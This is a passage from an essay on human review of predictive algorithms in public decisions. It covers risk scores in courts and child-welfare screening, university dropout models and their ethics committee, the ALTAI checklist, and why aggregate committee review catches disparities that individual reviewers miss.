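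American judges who see risk scores are already free to override them. In several places, they have often detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that discretion usually makes outcomes worse. These studies are good evidence that discretion can do so, but a reviewer who is less accurate than the software on average can still add useful information, as the emergency doctors did.

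Policymakers hope that explanations and published code will give reviewers the understanding they need. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. In another experiment, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. The later experiments with student data mostly found no benefit from explanations either.

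Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an algorithm, persists even after reviewers are trained and told to check the output. Seeing a risk score also leads judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight without noticing. A counsellor who looks at dropout scores all year might likewise pay less attention to a pupil who is miserable but certain to graduate.

Green adds that institutions adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This is a problem for a reviewer who has no outside information, but less of one for Ana's counsellor.

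### False security and misplaced blame

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because consulting a score is useful only if it sometimes changes the sentence, and the court had doubted that the score was good enough to justify that influence.

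Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use it. A head teacher could similarly blame a counsellor for acting on a forecast that the counsellor had no means of checking.

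Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would not make every tool acceptable. If a reviewer at Mount St. Mary's had corrected every wrong forecast, the university would only have become better at removing students who were going to struggle.

### Proof before use

Green would still allow both human reviewers and algorithms. He wants an agency to publish a written justification, then get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body, before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

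The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the software became. For other uses, the right arrangement depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, public tests of accuracy and fairness.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
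|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The agency must also test the combination of people and algorithm wherever the two would work together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep recording overrides and check them for racial disparities.

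Wisconsin's dropout scores would have had trouble passing an institutional review. Choosing the right help for a pupil takes a lot of discretion, so the state would have needed evidence that counsellors made better decisions with the scores than without them. The state kept no systematic records that could have provided this evidence.

Green's standard would delay useful tools, because he assumes that oversight is ineffective until experiments show otherwise. Schools would keep using hunches in the meantime. This delay is harder to justify for a list of pupils to phone than for a score that can keep a pupil out of a course. Green's rule might not cover the phone list, though, since he limits it to decisions above some threshold of importance.

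### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than Green's account would suggest. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records on the family. A fault then made some database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers followed the wrong scores.

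The tool labelled the families at highest risk "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate when a middling score was too low. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The difference was clear only among the highest scores, and even there they investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because the call about them could still be worrying.

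A "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, so the study shows that workers could make up for missing data. That is easier than noticing that a properly calculated forecast is mistaken. Their choices seem to have been good ones. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, the county later provided services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

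Green gives this study half a sentence and contrasts it with another study, in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The first study deserves more attention because its participants were professionals making real decisions, while much of Green's evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments.

But the call workers had advantages that a teacher reading a dropout score may lack. The call gave them a fresh account of the child's situation that the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which were still correct while the tool was reading zeros. Many had screened calls for years before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the records and experience both mattered, and question whether workers who started later would do as well.

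A teacher may get only a number based on last year's records, with no access to the records themselves. If she trained after the software arrived, she may never have had to judge a pupil's risk without it. The child welfare screeners that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied could compare a score with what a caller told them. A teacher has no similar source of information unless she talks to the pupil, although one who sees the pupil every day may know far more than any caller could tell her. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is not very reliable at predicting which students will succeed.

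The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. The screen showed them a score but none of the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the zeros, but might also have led workers to think they didn't need to check the original records.

### Two later field experiments

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. For a random set of families, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score before they decided whether to investigate. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

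The teams did not simply choose the families with the highest scores. The tool summarised a family's history but ignored the current allegation, so workers knew they had to consider the allegation themselves. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour helped, and that deciding in a group may have helped too. They estimate that the teams did at least as well as the tool would have alone, but the trial had no tool-only group to test this directly. The trial gives the kind of evidence Green asks for, though from real use rather than a preliminary experiment.

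In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

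The officers therefore protected applicants from an arbitrary feature of the software, but they may have done so by hardly using the software, which raises Green's complaint about the Wisconsin court again. The scores could still have been useful for deciding which applications to read first, but the experiment did not measure that.

### Washington State University's committee

Washington State University set up its own institutional review after the software was already in use. Kane and Davis (2026), in *Ethical Oversight of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, describe the university's "student support model". University staff built the model in 2021–22 to alert advisers, as early as possible in the first semester, to new students who might drop out within a year.

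At the start of the semester, the model used demographic data, school grades, location and unmet financial need, along with census figures on income, poverty and education for the area around the student's last school. Staff added course registrations, grades and holds on the student's account as these became available, and dropped inputs that had become less useful.

The developers fitted separate models for each campus, and for first-time and transfer students. A single model would have been accurate mainly for the largest campus. An earlier tool had put students from every year into one model. Students near the end of a degree had already shown that they could pass, so nearly every new student looked likely to leave by comparison. Advisers found its flags useless.

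The committee first met in October 2022, and the reading for that meeting included Green's article. The committee originally had 13 members, from advising, admissions, IT, student affairs and other parts of the university. It had no student or lawyer, though the university's new privacy officer joined later. Kane and Davis co-chaired it. Kane came from the office that had built the model, and Davis was a vice provost in the administration that had commissioned it, so the committee was not independent of the people whose work it reviewed.

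Members ruled out swipe-card records from student housing to protect students' privacy. Otherwise they mostly wanted more data, such as how often students logged on to Canvas. The model predicted poorly until midterm grades arrived, and by then many students were already in serious trouble.

Advisers saw the score on a dial, next to the student's courses and grades and a list of the factors behind it. The developers met with advisers to explain how to read the score. Advisers still found it hard to understand why the model had flagged a student, and many of the listed factors, such as the characteristics of a student's high school, were things nobody could change.

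The committee then assessed the project against a list adapted from the British government's data ethics framework. Seven members voted. The table shows some of the published percentages as numbers of people.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the project is publicly available | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Mechanisms for scrutiny exist | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The project promotes fair outcomes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
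| The public benefit is clear | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The model is reproducible and likely to be valid | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Long-term evaluation is in place | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The committee deserves credit for giving its own university such low marks, and Kane and Davis for publishing them. The vote on fairness, though, is only seven people's opinion. Separate models for each campus address one likely source of unequal error, but Kane and Davis don't report the rates of false alarms or missed cases by race, income or campus that would show whether the separate models worked.

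The committee recommended a website telling students about the model, better training for advisers and more involvement by teaching staff. The developers have since changed what the model predicts. A new version, still in testing, estimates whether a student will fail a course in the first term. It also compares the difficulty of the student's courses with their earlier results, which can reveal an overloaded timetable that an adviser can do something about. Advisers' complaints helped prompt this change, but no adviser could have made it by overriding individual scores.

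Kane and Davis acknowledge that the model can't tell whether illness or something else is causing a student's grades to fall, and that the university has no clear way to direct flagged students to help beyond their advisers and teachers. Students did not yet have a say in the project, and the committee was still debating whether to show them their scores. Kane and Davis also don't report whether more students stayed, or whether advisers noticed when flags were wrong. Green would have required evidence on both before the launch.

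### A school-failure predictor and the ALTAI checklist

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published a much longer checklist in 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Its 80 questions cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Using it is voluntary, though the AI Act imposes many of the same demands as duties. In *The ALTAI checklist as a tool to assess ethical and legal implications*, Fedele, Punzi and Tramacere (2024) applied it to a prototype they had built with data from two Portuguese secondary schools to predict which pupils would fail.

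Under technical robustness, they report that the model became less accurate when they moved it to another subject. It had learned from results in Portuguese, where it correctly predicted whether students would pass or fail 95% of the time. In mathematics it was right 82% of the time. A mathematics teacher who knew only the first figure would encounter more than three times as many errors as she expected, and might need several classes' results to notice.

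The answers on fairness are weaker. Fedele and colleagues deliberately did nothing to reduce bias in the first version, because they hoped that explanations would help teachers notice unfairness in their schools. This leaves individual reviewers to find the unfairness, which Green thinks people do badly. Fedele and colleagues also tentatively conclude that the model does not discriminate, since sex and age had little influence on its predictions. That doesn't follow, because a model can make more mistakes about one group than another without using group membership.

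Fedele and colleagues intend the tool to identify early which pupils need help, but in their main example a teacher consults it about what final grade to give. A forecast based mostly on earlier grades can't show what the pupil's latest work deserves. They do not treat this as a problem, and outsiders might have been quicker to object. Washington State's list of questions was far shorter than ALTAI, but people who had not built the model answered it.

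Fedele and colleagues recommend that schools set up an ethics board, with experts in technology and AI ethics, to monitor the system and hear complaints from outside. Few schools could staff one, so a district or ministry would probably have to run it for many schools. A shared board would also cover enough pupils to measure errors properly.

### What a committee can see

Suppose a university has 40 advisers, each responsible for 150 students who will stay, 15 of them from a minority group. The software wrongly flags 10% of the majority students and 20% of the minority students as likely to leave. A typical adviser will see three false alarms among her minority students. If the rates were equal, she would expect one or two, but nearly one adviser in five would still see three or more by chance, so she can't tell from her own students whether the rates differ. A committee with all the records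 would find 120 false alarms among 600 minority students, twice the 60 expected under equal rates and far too many to be chance.

The committee could keep the effects of tutoring out of these figures by testing the model on student records from before anyone acted on the scores.

Only combined records can show whether reviewers are treating groups differently. Lee and colleagues cite one study in which Allegheny County's workers narrowed the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. In another study they cite, Kentucky judges' overrides widened a racial gap in detention. The individual workers and judges could hardly have known whether they were narrowing or widening the gap.

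A committee that looks at totals will not learn that Ana broke her leg, and it could halve the number of false alarms without correcting hers. Committee review is also slow. Washington State's model updated its scores every night, while the committee met every three or four weeks. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that periodic review is poorly suited to continuous automated decisions, even if the system is fully interpretable.

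Institutional checks can also leave individuals without a remedy, as Ofqual's did in 2020. Green's proposal would have forced Ofqual to publish more, and sooner, but it would not have given a wrongly graded pupil an appeal, because it covers only the decision whether to adopt a system.

Reviewers can supply some of what a committee lacks if they can easily report what they find. In Allegheny County, workers could have noted a reason in two or three words, such as "history missing". Somebody who read fifty of those notes in a month might have looked for the broken query.
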